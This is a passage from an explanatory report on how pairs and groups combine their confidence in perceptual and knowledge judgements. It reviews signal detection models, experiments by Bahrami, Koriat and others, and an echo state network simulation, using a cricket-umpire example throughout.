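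Now suppose that the foot can land at any distance from the line, with all distances about equally likely over a wide range. Given an impression x, the probability that the foot was over the line is H(x/σ), or H(z), so a z of 0.75 now means 77% confidence for either umpire. Both umpires are perfectly calibrated, but their confidence reveals only z. The ideal weights on z are still proportional to 1/σ, so someone has to supply the weights separately.

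Here is the same delivery under both assumptions:

| | Always 2 cm from the line | Any distance from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Qodrat, impression 3 cm over | 68% for "over" | 77% for "over" |
| Jalal, impression 1 cm behind | 73% for "behind" | 69% for "behind" |
| The more confident umpire's call | Behind | Over |
| Best call with full information | Behind (56%) | Behind (54%) |

In the right-hand column, following the more confident of two calibrated umpires gives the wrong call more often than not. Qodrat is right on 77% of all the deliveries that look 3 cm over to him. But those include some on which the foot was 6 or 8 cm over, and Jalal's impression makes such distances very unlikely. On the remaining deliveries, Qodrat is right less than 77% of the time.

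In the terms used earlier, shared difficulty breaks conditional independence. The umpires' noise is still independent at any given distance. But if we know only that the foot was over the line, a mistake by Qodrat suggests that it was close, and close deliveries are hard for Jalal too. Suppose the foot lands 1 cm from the line on half of all deliveries and 8 cm from it on the other half. Jalal is then wrong 15% of the time overall, but 12% of the time when Qodrat is right and 29% when Qodrat is wrong. Adding the log odds is correct only if those last two figures are the same.

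This happens only when the umpires share the difficulty. Suppose the foot is always 2 cm from the line, but Qodrat sometimes has the sun in his eyes and, independently, a batsman sometimes blocks Jalal's view. If each umpire notices and lowers his confidence accordingly, adding their log odds is still ideal. Bang (2015) points out in *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making* that a probability, unlike a raw feeling of certainty, can be compared across people. That is true in all of these cases, but comparing probabilities is not the best way to combine them when the umpires share a range of difficulties.

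The experiments on pairs lie between the two extremes. Bahrami and colleagues raised the contrast of the target by 1.5, 3.5, 7 or 15 percentage points, so the difficulty varied within a limited range and was the same for both partners on each trial. Suppose two observers know these four levels, one has a σ of 4 points and the other a σ of 10, and each has an impression exactly one σ from zero. Their calibrated confidence would be 82% and 74% respectively, whereas with an unlimited range it would be 84% for both. Sharing confidence therefore conveys part of the difference in σ, and a perfectly calibrated pair could in principle do somewhat better in this task than the WCS formula predicts. The 0.41 threshold, which is exact for pairs who share z, is only approximate for pairs who share calibrated probabilities over a limited range.

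Real people may report neither. In *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015) distinguish confidence based on the strength of the sensory signal from confidence based on the probability that the answer is right. If people reported only the strength of the signal, x, without allowing for their own noise, a pair that added those reports would need a slope ratio above 0.58 to gain anything (own derivation). Qodrat and Jalal would then do worse together than Jalal alone.

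Bang's experiments suggest that people can compute the probability itself. But Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, found that simple rules of thumb described participants' confidence ratings better than Bayes' rule did, although participants did take sensory noise into account. So there is some evidence that people scale their impressions by their own noise, as WCS requires, but less evidence that their stated percentages are exactly right.

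### A partner whose reliability is on record

For two people, the 0.41 threshold exists because σ is hard to put into words. But engineers can measure the camera system's σ by testing it on deliveries with known foot positions, and they can measure Qodrat's in the same way. Given both figures, whoever combines the judgements can weight each z by 1/σ, and the WCS limit no longer applies.

With some numbers filled in, this is enough to answer the opening question about Qodrat and the camera. We take "pretty sure" to mean 77% and the camera's σ to be 1 cm, and assume that both are calibrated for deliveries at any distance. Qodrat's 77% for "behind" then corresponds to an impression about 3 cm behind the line, and the camera's 0.7 for "over" to a reading about half a centimetre over it. If the pair weights the impression and the reading by 1/σ², it should call "over" with 63% confidence, even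 though Qodrat is more confident than the camera.

If the foot always landed 2 cm from the line, the same two percentages would lead to the opposite answer. Their log odds would contain all the relevant information, and adding them would give "behind" with 59% confidence. Before combining a person's confidence with a machine's score, it therefore helps to know whether the cases vary in difficulty and whether the same cases are hard for both.

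Measuring σ properly takes some work, but a count of mistakes may be enough. Migdał and colleagues showed that error rates are proportional to σ when the distances are spread evenly over a wide range. If Qodrat gets 8% of a set of deliveries wrong and the camera gets 2% of them wrong, the camera's σ is about a quarter of his, so his z should get a quarter of the weight given to the camera's.

The weight doesn't have to be exact either. Suppose the weaker partner's z gets k times the weight of the stronger partner's. The pair beats its better member as long as

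k < 2r/(1 − r²)

where r is again the ratio of the slopes (own derivation). With r at 0.25, any weight for Qodrat between zero and 0.53 is an improvement on the camera alone. Equal weights, which is what a pair gives when it knows nothing about reliability, correspond to k = 1. Putting 1 into the formula gives back the threshold of √2 − 1.

Even with ideal weights, Qodrat and the camera together make only 3% fewer mistakes than the camera alone. With equal weights they would make 13% more, so most of the value of knowing σ lies in avoiding that loss. The measured σ also has to fit the conditions. If the engineers tested the camera in daylight and the match runs into the evening, the camera's weight will be too high, unless the system can estimate its own noise for each delivery and report that as well.

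If Qodrat combines the judgements himself, he still has to use the figures well. Sorkin's experiments, designed partly with machine sensors in mind, give some reason to hope that he can. Participants judged a display and then saw estimates from between 3 and 17 simulated team members. The weights they gave to their own estimate and to the others were close to ideal. In another experiment, participants had to weigh two sets of simulated advisers against each other. They gave slightly too much weight to the set whose members were individually more accurate and tended to agree with one another, even when the two sets contained the same amount of information overall.

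## Experiments on pairs judging faint contrasts

WCS predicts that very unequal pairs do worse together than their better member does alone. To test this, experimenters have to measure each member's slope separately, as well as the pair's.

### The task

*Joint perceptual decision-making* (2014) describes a set-up in which two people sit at right angles to each other in a dark room, each in front of a screen. Both screens show the same two displays, one second apart. Each display is a ring of six small patches of blurred stripes, called Gabor patches, and lasts 85 milliseconds. In one of the displays, one patch has slightly more contrast than all the others. The partners have to say whether this oddball was in the first display or the second.

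Each partner first answers privately, and then the screens show both answers. If the answers match, that becomes the pair's answer. If they differ, the partners talk for as long as they like until they agree on one, and they take turns entering the joint answer. The screens then show whether each partner and the pair were right. After a short practice, a pair usually does 256 of these trials.

The ordinary patches have a contrast of 10%, and the oddball has between 1.5 and 15 percentage points more. An observer with a σ of 10 points would be right 56% of the time at the smallest difference and 93% at the largest. The experimenters fit a psychometric function to each member's private answers and another to the pair's answers, then compare the slopes. Over 256 trials, this observer's estimated slope would have a standard error of about 13% (own calculations).

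A pair's decision can differ from a member's only on trials where the two members disagree. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, which used the same displays, members disagreed on 39% of trials (own calculation).

### Talk, noise and silence

*Optimally interacting minds* reports four experiments with this task. In the table, t is the average difference divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the true difference were zero.

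| Experiment | Pairs | Compared with the better member | Compared with WCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk and feedback, same displays | 15 | Better: t(14) = 5.24, p < 0.001 | No significant difference |
| Hidden noise, equal for both partners | 11 | Better: t(10) = 2.50, p = 0.03 | No significant difference |
| Same pairs, trials without noise | 11 | Better: t(10) = 3.38, p = 0.007 | No significant difference |
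| Same pairs, noise for one partner only | 11 | No significant difference: t(21) = 0.68, p = 0.54 | No significant difference |
| Feedback but no talk | 14 | No significant difference: t(13) = 0.18, p = 0.85 | Worse: t(13) = 5.91, p < 0.0001 |
| Talk but no feedback | 11 | Better: t(10) = 2.68, p = 0.022 | No significant difference: t(10) = 1.16, p = 0.27 |

In the basic version, with talk and feedback, the weaker partner's slope was always more than half the stronger partner's. These pairs beat their better members, which rules out both the coin-flip model and the behaviour and feedback model, but the result fits WCS and DSS equally well. *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* (Haller, Bang and colleagues, 2018) reused 14 of these pairs as an adult comparison group. On average, the pairs' slopes were 101% of the WCS prediction, with a 95% confidence interval from 93% to 109% (own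 calculation of the interval). For partners this similar, DSS predicts a slope at most about 5% higher than WCS does, so 15 pairs were too few to separate the two models.

The experimenters therefore made some partners unequal by adding visual noise to the patches. On each trial, both partners, one or neither saw the noise, and nobody told the participants. The benefit disappeared when only one partner saw it. In most cases where the weaker slope was less than 0.4 times the stronger, the pair did worse than its better member. The unequal pairs also performed well below the DSS prediction (t(21) = 4.52, p < 0.001).

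Each of the 11 pairs supplied four data points, one for each way of assigning the noise. A straight line through all 44 gives

collective benefit = 0.74 + 0.60r

where r is the ratio of the weaker slope to the stronger. WCS predicts 0.71 for both numbers. The fitted line passes 1 at an r of 0.43, very close to the predicted 0.41 (own calculation). The standard errors are 0.05 for the intercept and 0.09 for the slope, but the analysis treats the 44 points as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

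Because the noise moved between partners at random, no pair could learn whose view was worse on a given trial. Individuals who judged a ridge by sight and touch coped with the same difficulty, but pairs who talked to each other did not.

In the experiment in which partners did not talk, they saw each other's choices, and the computer picked one of the two choices at random when they disagreed. These pairs performed almost exactly as well as their better members, as the behaviour and feedback model predicts.

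In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016) use this result to answer the objection that the gain may be only a statistical artefact, unrelated to interaction, since pooling two estimates with independent errors can help by itself. They point out that the silent pairs also had two opinions and gained nothing. But the silent pairs had only two votes, which together cannot beat the better voter. The gain from talking may well be ordinary averaging, which is possible because talking lets the partners find out how strong each opinion is.

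Pairs that never learned who was right still gained. *Learning to Make Collective Decisions* (2013) offers another explanation for such gains, a reinforcement-learning model that learns from the outcomes of earlier trials. The model also beat the better member when applied to the pairs who talked. But a pair without feedback has no outcomes to learn from, so this kind of learning cannot fully explain the gains. Pairs do still seem to learn in some way. Bahrami and colleagues describe a later study in which pairs without feedback gained nothing at first, then improved with practice until they did as well as pairs with feedback. Neither WCS nor DSS includes an effect of practice.

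The way these experiments choose between the two models has a weakness. Each formula gives the best result a pair could reach with a certain kind of information. A pair that falls short of the DSS limit may lack that information, or may have it and use it badly. *Optimally interacting minds* admits that its data cannot rule out bad use of the information, but considers it unlikely because the experimenters never observed a pair discussing contrast and reliability separately. The conversations support this view. According to Bahrami and colleagues, people mostly said things like "I was not so sure" or "I saw it clearly", and a pair started using a numerical scale unprompted in only one of 30 sessions.

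WCS had an easier test, since it passed whenever its prediction did not differ significantly from the result. With 11 to 15 pairs, even quite large differences can fail to reach significance. The fitted line is better evidence for WCS than any of these tests, because the data could easily have produced a different line.

### Talking or moving a marker

Because the noise was random, the partners had good reason not to know whom to trust. Bahrami and colleagues removed this difficulty in 2012. They first tested both partners alone for 128 trials, then added noise to the weaker one's display throughout the main experiment, again without saying so. Feedback after every trial showed both partners who was right.

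Fifteen pairs who settled their disagreements by talking did significantly worse than the better member of each pair (t(14) = −2.34, p = 0.03), even though one partner was plainly making more mistakes.

Another 15 pairs could not talk. Each partner slid a marker along a line, to the left for the first display and to the right for the second, by one to five steps depending on how sure he was. If they disagreed, each saw where the other had put his marker, and one of them made the final choice. A partition and earphones prevented any other communication. On average, these pairs did slightly better than their better members, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). Their collective benefit was significantly higher than that of the pairs who talked (p = 0.014).

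The pairs with markers also tended to do better than WCS allows (p = 0.08). If that was not chance, they must have done more than add up confidence. They may have learned from the feedback to discount the noisier partner's marker, which could raise their performance as far as the DSS limit. Bahrami and colleagues suspect that people who talk to each other tend to treat their opinions as equally reliable, whatever the feedback shows.

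They then compared talking and markers without any added noise. This time 59 pairs worked in one of four ways:

| | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| Without talk | No gain | Gain not quite significant (p = 0.064) |
| With talk | Clear gain (p < 0.0001) | Smaller gain (p = 0.026) |

Pairs now did best when they only talked, and did worse when they also used markers (p = 0.016 for the difference). Bahrami and colleagues think that rating one's own confidence takes attention away from the conversation. They advise partners to talk when their slope ratio is above 0.6 and to use markers when it is lower.

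This advice is not well enough supported. It depends on comparing separate groups of about 15 pairs, all men. The data on pairs who only talked and pairs who only saw each other's choices came from the 2010 paper, so the strong result for talking is not an independent confirmation. When Bang and colleagues reanalysed data from 29 of the pairs who had markers, they found no significant difference on any of their measures between those who could also talk and those who could not.

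A much larger study also found an advantage for talking, but on general knowledge questions. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, tested 105 pairs. Verbal discussion led to higher accuracy overall than seeing the partner's answer with a numerical confidence rating, but pairs in which both people were habitually unconfident gained equally from both. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the people who talked had to agree on one answer while those who saw ratings each gave their own. The study also grouped people by their usual confidence rather than by ability, so its results don't show whether numerical ratings help when one partner is much better than the other.

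### Pushing a handle

In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, each partner answered by moving a handle left or right, and the partners neither talked nor rated their confidence. The two handles moved independently for the private answers. When the partners disagreed, motors linked the handles so that each could feel the other's push. The pair chose a side by moving there and holding still for one second.

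The results were much like those for talking. Pairs with a slope ratio above 0.4 beat their better members, and pairs below it did worse. The fitted line was 0.66 + 0.64r, which reaches 1 at r = 0.53 (own calculation). A joint decision took 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 13.9 seconds in five of the earlier groups that talked.

The paper's trial counts imply that the group below 0.4 contained only 4 of the 17 pairs (own calculation), although the reported degrees of freedom suggest five.

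Whether the handles conveyed confidence is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. In 88.5% of joint decisions, the pair chose the side towards which someone first moved a handle 5% of the way. The person who got their way also pushed harder, with a peak force of 0.75 newtons against 0.43. People tend to respond faster when they are surer, so an early move could well be a sign of confidence. But the experimenters collected no confidence ratings, so they could not check whether the people who moved first were surer on those trials.

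### Adolescents

Haller and colleagues gave the original task, with discussion and feedback, to 34 pairs of male friends, but raised the contrasts to make the oddball easier to see.

| | Ages 8 to 13 | Ages 14 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18 | 16 |
| Average accuracy alone | 70% | 78% |
| Average accuracy as a pair | 76% | 85% |
| Average slope ratio | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Collective benefit | 1.13 | 1.25 |
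| WCS prediction at the average slope ratio (own calculation) | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| DSS prediction at the average slope ratio (own calculation) | 1.22 | 1.25 |

In both age groups, pairs beat their better member. The adult pairs performed as WCS predicts, but the adolescent pairs reached only 94% of the prediction, a significant shortfall (p = 0.033). The paper still calls adolescents' group decisions optimal, because the adolescent pairs did not differ significantly from the adult pairs (p = 0.14). With groups this small, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two were equally good.

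The younger pairs' shortfall came from the second half of the session, when they no longer gained significantly from working together. Their private answers did not get worse, so they were not simply tired. Haller and colleagues suggest that the ability to keep up a joint activity develops later than the ability to make a joint decision.

### Attempts that came out differently

Nobody seems to have published a preregistered repeat of the 2010 experiments. The closest thing to a repeat is the placebo condition of a drug trial. Wright, Bahrami and colleagues (2012), in *Testosterone disrupts human collaboration by increasing egocentric choices*, tested 17 pairs of women on a very similar contrast task, once after a dose of testosterone and once after a placebo.

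On the placebo day, the average slope was 3.80 for the better members, 2.41 for the weaker ones and 4.24 for the pairs. The pairs' gain of 0.44 over their better members is not statistically significant (t = 1.6, p = 0.13), which taken alone would be a failure to replicate. However, the pairs came within 4% of the 4.39 that WCS predicts from these averages (own calculations). Under WCS, partners this unequal should gain only about 15%, and 17 pairs are too few to detect such a gain reliably when pairs vary as much as these did.

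Testosterone removed the gain from deciding together because the women gave way to their partners less often. It did not affect their private accuracy. When a woman announced the joint decision, the average ratio of choosing her own answer to choosing her partner's was 1.26 on placebo and 1.61 on testosterone. To benefit, partners evidently have to be willing to act on each other's confidence as well as share it.

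Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues (2025), in *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences*, preregistered their predictions for a task with smells. Twenty pairs took two parts of a standard clinical test, telling smells apart and picking the right name for a smell from a list. Overall, the pairs did not reliably beat their better members in either part. In telling smells apart, they scored about half a point more out of 16, but the confidence interval ran from a third of a point worse to 1.4 points better. In naming smells, the average difference was exactly zero.

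The "collective benefit" in the paper's title refers to pairs with similar abilities. Yavuz and colleagues found that similarity predicted the benefit in some of their analyses, as it had in the contrast experiments. This relationship is harder to interpret than it looks, because similarity and collective benefit are both ratios with the better member's measured score as the denominator. If two people are equally good but one scores 10% higher by luck, their similarity drops by about 10 percentage points. The higher score is also about 5% above their average, so the collective benefit drops by about 5 points. Luck alone therefore produces a regression slope of about 0.5 (own derivation).

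The smell study can avoid this problem because everyone had also taken the test alone about 40 days earlier, and luck on the first day can't affect the benefit measured on the second. For naming smells, the slope of benefit against similarity was 0.52 when both were measured on the same day, but only 0.08 when similarity came from the earlier day, as one would expect if luck had produced most of the relationship. For telling smells apart, the slope was 0.34 with same-day similarity and 0.71 with the earlier scores, so that relationship looks real. The naming scores were less stable between the two days, though, which could have hidden a real effect for naming.

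The same problem affects the contrast experiments, but less. In the experiment with hidden noise, most of the variation in similarity was real because the experimenters had created it. Luck also can't explain why very unequal pairs do worse than their better member. When one partner is far better, chance rarely changes which partner scores higher, so a pair that followed its better member would show a collective benefit of about 1.

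Even a real link between partners' similarity and their collective benefit doesn't show that they share confidence. In *Performance similarities predict collective benefits in dyadic and triadic joint visual search* (Wahn, Czeszumski and König, 2018), pairs searched for targets together but were not allowed to exchange any information during the task. They still did better than their better members, and more similar pairs gained more. The direct signal sharing (DSS) model also predicts larger gains for more similar partners, but it doesn't predict that a pair will do worse than its better member when the ratio of the partners' sensitivities falls below 0.41.

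That loss may not occur in every task. Kawachi and Kawachi (2026), in *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, showed 22 pairs of friends two photographs in rapid alternation, which were either identical or differed by one added object. Individuals noticed 53% of the changes and pairs noticed 70%, while false alarms stayed at about 1%. The pairs were also significantly more sensitive than their better members. To test whether answering twice explained the gain, the experimenters had 26 other people judge alone, wait 15 seconds and judge again, and found no change in their sensitivity.

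This task is closer to the "truth wins" model. Someone who has spotted the added object is usually very sure of it, and someone who hasn't has little reason to object. Kawachi and Kawachi suggest that in such cases even partners of unequal sensitivity may gain. If pairs had reported a change whenever either partner had seen one, and the partners' misses had been independent, they would have caught 78% of the changes (own calculation). Pairs therefore seem to have rejected some correct sightings.

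### Who took part

All the participants in the 2012 experiments were men from one Danish university, and each knew his partner. Neither the partners' sex nor whether they knew each other seems to matter much. The partners who pushed handles were not friends, and about half of those pairs were a man and a woman, yet their results fell close to the same line. Haller and colleagues also cite two studies of adults in which male, female and mixed pairs behaved similarly, and another in which knowing one's partner made no difference.

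The small number of very unequal pairs is a bigger concern. The evidence that such pairs lose by working together comes from the 11 pairs with hidden noise, the 15 pairs who talked while one partner had noise throughout, and the four or five pairs who pushed handles. Except in the pairs who pushed handles, the experimenters created most of the inequality by degrading one partner's view.

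## Following the more confident person without discussion

In the contrast experiments, pairs gained when each partner could find out how sure the other was, usually by talking. The psychologist Asher Koriat tested whether two people need to meet to get this benefit.

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) gave the contrast task to 38 students, who worked alone. They all saw the same 256 trials and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. In the analysis, Koriat formed 19 pairs of people with similar accuracy and standardised the ratings so that everyone had the same average confidence and the same spread. On each trial, the more confident member's answer was taken as the pair's answer. Koriat named this method maximum confidence slating.

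The better member of each pair was right on 67.8% of trials on average, and the pairs were right on 69.9%. Eighteen of the 19 pairs beat their better member without discussion. When Koriat added a third person to each pair, the most confident of the three was right on 71.9% of trials.

The two people disagreed on about 39% of trials. The more confident person was right on 56% of those, so confidence was a weak guide, though better than chance. If everyone had reported the ratio of impression to noise perfectly, the pairs' accuracy under the WCS formula would have been about 72.5%. By using the ratings, the pairs therefore achieved about half of the available gain over the average member (own calculations).

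### When most people are wrong

When two people disagree about a question that misleads most people, the more confident one is probably wrong. Koriat gives the example of whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney, and contrasts it with whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, where the more confident person is probably right.

Koriat tested the rule on representative questions, such as which of two randomly chosen European countries is larger, and on sets chosen to include many misleading questions. The table combines the main results with those in the supplement to Koriat (2012).

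| Task | Better member | More confident member's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast oddball | 67.8% | 69.9% |
| Which country has the larger area | 78.4% | 81.4% |
| Which country has more people | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| Which line is longer, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| Which line is longer, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% |
| Which shape is larger, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Which shape is larger, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% |
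| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6% | 85.6% |
| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% |

On the misleading line and shape questions combined, the rule was right 19.9% of the time, less often than even the weaker members (25.2%). Taking the *less* confident member's answer would have been right 31.9% of the time. The drop on misleading general knowledge questions was not statistically significant. For lines and shapes, the rule beats the better member overall as long as fewer than about a third of the questions are misleading (own calculation).

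Signal detection theory predicts the reversal. Suppose a low sun makes every foot behind the line look as if it were over it. The umpires' impressions then centre on the wrong side, and the strongest impression is usually the most misleading. If two observers are equally good, adding the ratios centres their combined impression √2 times as far from the line, in units of noise, as either one's alone, whichever side it is on. Two people who are each right 82% of the time would be right 90% of the time together, but two who are each right 26% of the time would drop to 18% (own derivation).

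Koriat explains confidence with his self-consistency model. A person considering a question draws a few clues from a pool that people with similar experience share. They choose the answer that most of the clues favour, and they are more confident the more consistently the clues favour it. Confidence is therefore higher for more popular answers, and it is a guide to accuracy only because the popular answer is right on most questions.

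Suppose each person draws five clues about Australia's capital from a pool in which 70% point to Sydney. About 16% of people will answer Canberra, with an average of 3.2 clues supporting their answer, compared with 3.8 for those who answer Sydney. If two people follow whoever has more clues supporting their answer, and toss a coin when they are level, they will be right only 10% of the time (own calculation).

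Pooling also changes little unless the two people draw different clues. Koriat had 50 students judge the lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and took each student's more confident answer. On questions that most people get right, this raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%. The gain was smaller than for two people because a student's two answers correlated at 0.63, compared with 0.02 for members of a pair.

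### Talking made the errors worse

Talking might help a pair notice that a question is misleading. Koriat tested this in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015) with 80 real pairs. Forty pairs compared two lines, which stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted, and the other 40 answered true-or-false questions about geography. Everyone first answered alone, then each pair talked and agreed on an answer.

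| Average over both experiments | Most people right | Most people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Individual members (own calculation) | 80.7% | 33.8% |
| More confident member's answer | 84.0% | 30.8% |
| Pair after talking (own calculation for the last column) | 87.5% | 24.6% |

Discussion changed accuracy in the same direction as the rule did, but by more. The more confident member prevailed in only 58% of disagreements about lines and 65% of those about geography, so the pairs weren't simply following that person. Koriat suggests that they also exchanged arguments, and that arguments for a wrong answer can be quite convincing. When members of the geography pairs later answered alone again, their accuracy on the misleading questions had dropped from 34% to 26%.

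Unlike in the 2012 study, the rule did worse than the better member, who scored 86.5%, on questions that most people got right. This is weak evidence against the rule because each member answered only 8 or 14 such questions. Even if both members were equally able, luck would put the higher scorer six or seven points above the average (own calculation).

The pairs also became more confident when they shouldn't have. In the line experiment, members who disagreed had an average confidence of 72% before talking and 76% afterwards. Two independent observers who disagree should normally end up less sure than the more confident of them. Across all the line questions, the pairs were no more accurate than their members, which suggests that they didn't find good new reasons in the 73 seconds they spent talking.

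The Psychologist reports that Ralph Hertwig, commenting on the 2012 results, asked whether any cue could reveal in advance which questions the crowd would get wrong. In Koriat's later work, however, people failed to pick out the misleading questions even after being warned that some questions fool most people.

### One choice, different confidence

When two people judge a question with two possible answers, the earlier formulas choose the more confident person's answer. Suppose Qodrat is 80% confident in "over" and Jalal is 70% confident in "behind". Counting "over" as positive, the total is positive in both z-scores (0.84 − 0.52) and log odds (1.39 − 0.85), so both formulas choose "over".

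The same goes for any other conversion f that is zero at 50%, rises with confidence, and treats the two answers alike, because f(p) − f(q) is positive whenever p is greater than q. But both people must use the same scale. If Jalal's "70%" means what Qodrat would call 85%, all three methods give the wrong call.

They differ in how confident the pair should then be. The z-scores in the table assume that the umpires are equally precise and that the foot can land at any distance. Adding log odds assumes conditional independence. All the figures are this report's own.

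| | 80% "over" against 70% "behind" | Both 60% "over" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the more confident member's figure | 80% | 60% |
| Add z-scores | 59% | 64% |
| Add log odds | 63% | 69% |

The choice of method matters if the umpires should penalise the bowler only when they are at least 65% sure. In the disagreement, only the figure of 80% is high enough. When both umpires lean towards "over", only the log odds give a high enough figure. The choice also matters to an umpire who could ask for a replay, but not to someone who just wants to know which answer is more likely.

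With three judges, following the most confident one can give a different answer from summing their log odds or z-scores. If one umpire is 80% confident in "over" and two are 70% confident in "behind", the most confident umpire's answer is "over", but both sums favour "behind". If the figures are 99% against 90% and 90%, the summed log odds favour the single umpire's answer, at 55%, while the summed z-scores favour the other two's (own calculations).

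### The rule against real pairs

Koriat had matched his 2012 pairs for accuracy, which is the easiest case for the rule. Bang and colleagues applied the rule to 29 real pairs without matching them. These pairs had shown their confidence with markers in the earlier contrast experiments, so Bang and colleagues could compare the rule's answer with the pair's own decision every time the two people disagreed.

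The rule beat the better member only when the weaker member's slope was more than about 0.6 times the better member's. WCS predicts a threshold of 0.41. Imprecise ratings would raise the threshold, because they reduce the gain for every pair. The 0.6 estimate is rough, because chance error in measuring the better member's slope affects both the pair's measured similarity and its measured benefit, as it did in the smell study.

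The pairs' real decisions were better than the rule's when the slope ratio was below 0.8, but no better when it was above 0.8. The pairs seem to have learned whose confidence to trust, because they more often followed the member whose ratings better separated right answers from wrong ones. The difference between the two members in this ability accounted for about a third of the variation in whose answer prevailed.

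Standardising the ratings slightly helped similar partners, probably by removing differences in how they used the scale. It slightly harmed dissimilar pairs, those with a ratio below 0.6. A good observer may be more confident than a poor one for good reason, and standardising removes that difference too.

Bang and colleagues also tried speed as a stand-in for confidence, but following whoever answered faster helped only five of the 29 pairs.

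The advantage unequal partners get from making real decisions together may come from the feedback after each trial rather than from conversation, since pairs who had only markers did about as well as those who could also talk. A formula could use the same feedback to give the better member more weight, which maximum confidence slating never does.

### Groups of three

Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, compared real groups with the log-odds formula in a task where its assumptions hold. Each of three people saw a rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks. A computer generated all three sequences with the same simulated coin, which was either fair or produced red 60% of the time. The members saw different sequences, so their evidence was conditionally independent. Working alone, each member first judged whether the coin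 was fair and stated their confidence. The three then talked and gave a joint answer.

Seven groups each made 12 decisions. The real groups chose the coin that the disks favoured 76.2% of the time, as did a vote weighted by the log odds of the members' confidence. A simple majority vote did so 66.7% of the time. The difference is eight decisions, 64 correct out of 84 compared with 56 (own calculation).

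Meyen and colleagues described how real groups departed from the formula by raising each member's log-odds weight to a power β and multiplying the resulting total by γ when calculating the group's confidence. Both are 1 in the formula, and β is 0 in a simple majority vote. They estimated β at 0.67, so groups weighted their members more equally than they should have. In one set-up, an ideal observer would be 76% confident and two others only 51%. The first should then count about 29 times as much as each of the others, but with a β of 0.67 it counts only about 9.5 times as much (own calculation).

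The evidence for this equal weighting is mixed. One statistical test favoured the model with β free to vary, but a comparison that penalised the extra parameter was inconclusive. There is stronger evidence that the groups' confidence was too low. With the estimated γ of 0.53, a group whose members' evidence justified 90% confidence would report about 76% (own calculation, with β at 1). The groups had a financial incentive to report their confidence accurately.

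In all four set-ups that Meyen and colleagues used, the answer with the most evidence behind it was also the answer that an ideal version of the most confident member would give, so the match in accuracy doesn't favour the weighted vote over maximum confidence slating. The better evidence for weighting is that real majorities sometimes overruled the most confident person, even more readily than the formula would.

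### Does interaction add anything?

The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* describes an experiment in which Allison Brennan and Jim Enns asked whether collaboration helps people only because two chances of finding the answer are better than one, or also because they interact. Pairs counted targets on a screen faster than two people working independently could have.

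Hsieh, Fifić and Yang (2020), in *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, looked for such a boost in both speed and accuracy. They tested seven pairs on the contrast task and 23 pairs on a simpler task of detecting a striped patch. Participants first worked alone and rated their confidence. Later they saw the same trials, and one member of the pair answered. In the collaborative condition, the screen also showed both partners' earlier answers and confidence ratings. The partners were not allowed to talk.

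The efficiency measure compares the pair's response times with a baseline. Let F(t) be the proportion of correct responses made by time t. If two people work independently and the pair has to wait for both, the pair's proportion is F₁(t) × F₂(t). The measure is

C(t) = [ln F₁(t) + ln F₂(t)] / ln F₁₂(t)

where F₁₂ is the proportion the real pair achieved. A value above 1 means that the pair was faster than the baseline. All seven pairs in the contrast task scored above 1 throughout, as did most pairs in the detection task. Hsieh and colleagues take this as evidence of a collective benefit.

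But the baseline uses the time until both people have answered, while only one person answered in the experiment. If that person ignored the partner and answered at their usual speed, C would be about 2 for equally fast partners (own derivation). A score above 1 therefore doesn't show that interaction helped. The average response times in the contrast task are also consistent with interaction not helping, since collaborating pairs took 0.59 seconds, between 0.55 for the better members and 0.64 for the worse.

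The accuracy results are more useful and favour pooling. In the detection task, pairs beat their better member when the slope ratio was above about 0.57, close to the threshold that Bang and colleagues found for the rule. The partners had only recorded answers and confidence to go on, plus another look at the display, which may have contributed to the gain.

Bruna, Dale and colleagues (2026) use a computer model to make a new argument for interaction. In *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks*, they trained pairs of neural networks called echo state networks to identify which of nine men was speaking in a short recording of vowels. The internal connections of an echo state network are random and fixed, and training sets only its output layer. Each network receives its own output as feedback while it processes a recording.

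Bruna and colleagues compared two arrangements, in both of which the model added up the two networks' outputs. In the first, each network worked independently. In the second, each network received the average of both outputs as feedback at every step, so the networks could influence each other while they were still reaching a decision.

| | Independent outputs added up | Shared feedback | Human pairs in the contrast task |
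|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity at which the pair equals its better member | 0.79 | 0.55 | about 0.42 |
| Pairs that did worse than their better member | 72% | 53% | 32% |

Pairs of networks with shared feedback come closer to the human results. Bruna and colleagues take this as a sign that people's benefit from working together depends on interaction during the decision. The comparison is loose, though, because similarity is a ratio of accuracies for the networks and a ratio of slopes for people, and because more than half of the pairs with shared feedback still did worse by working together.

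The gain from shared feedback also depended on some networks being unstable. Their own feedback drove their outputs further and further from the correct values, and averaging with a partner limited this drift. Sharing feedback added much less for networks trained to be stable. Bruna and colleagues compare the unstable networks to a student who overthinks a question and changes a correct answer. People may sometimes do that, but Koriat's pairs of students beat their better member without influencing each other, so a gain on the contrast task doesn't seem to require such a correction.

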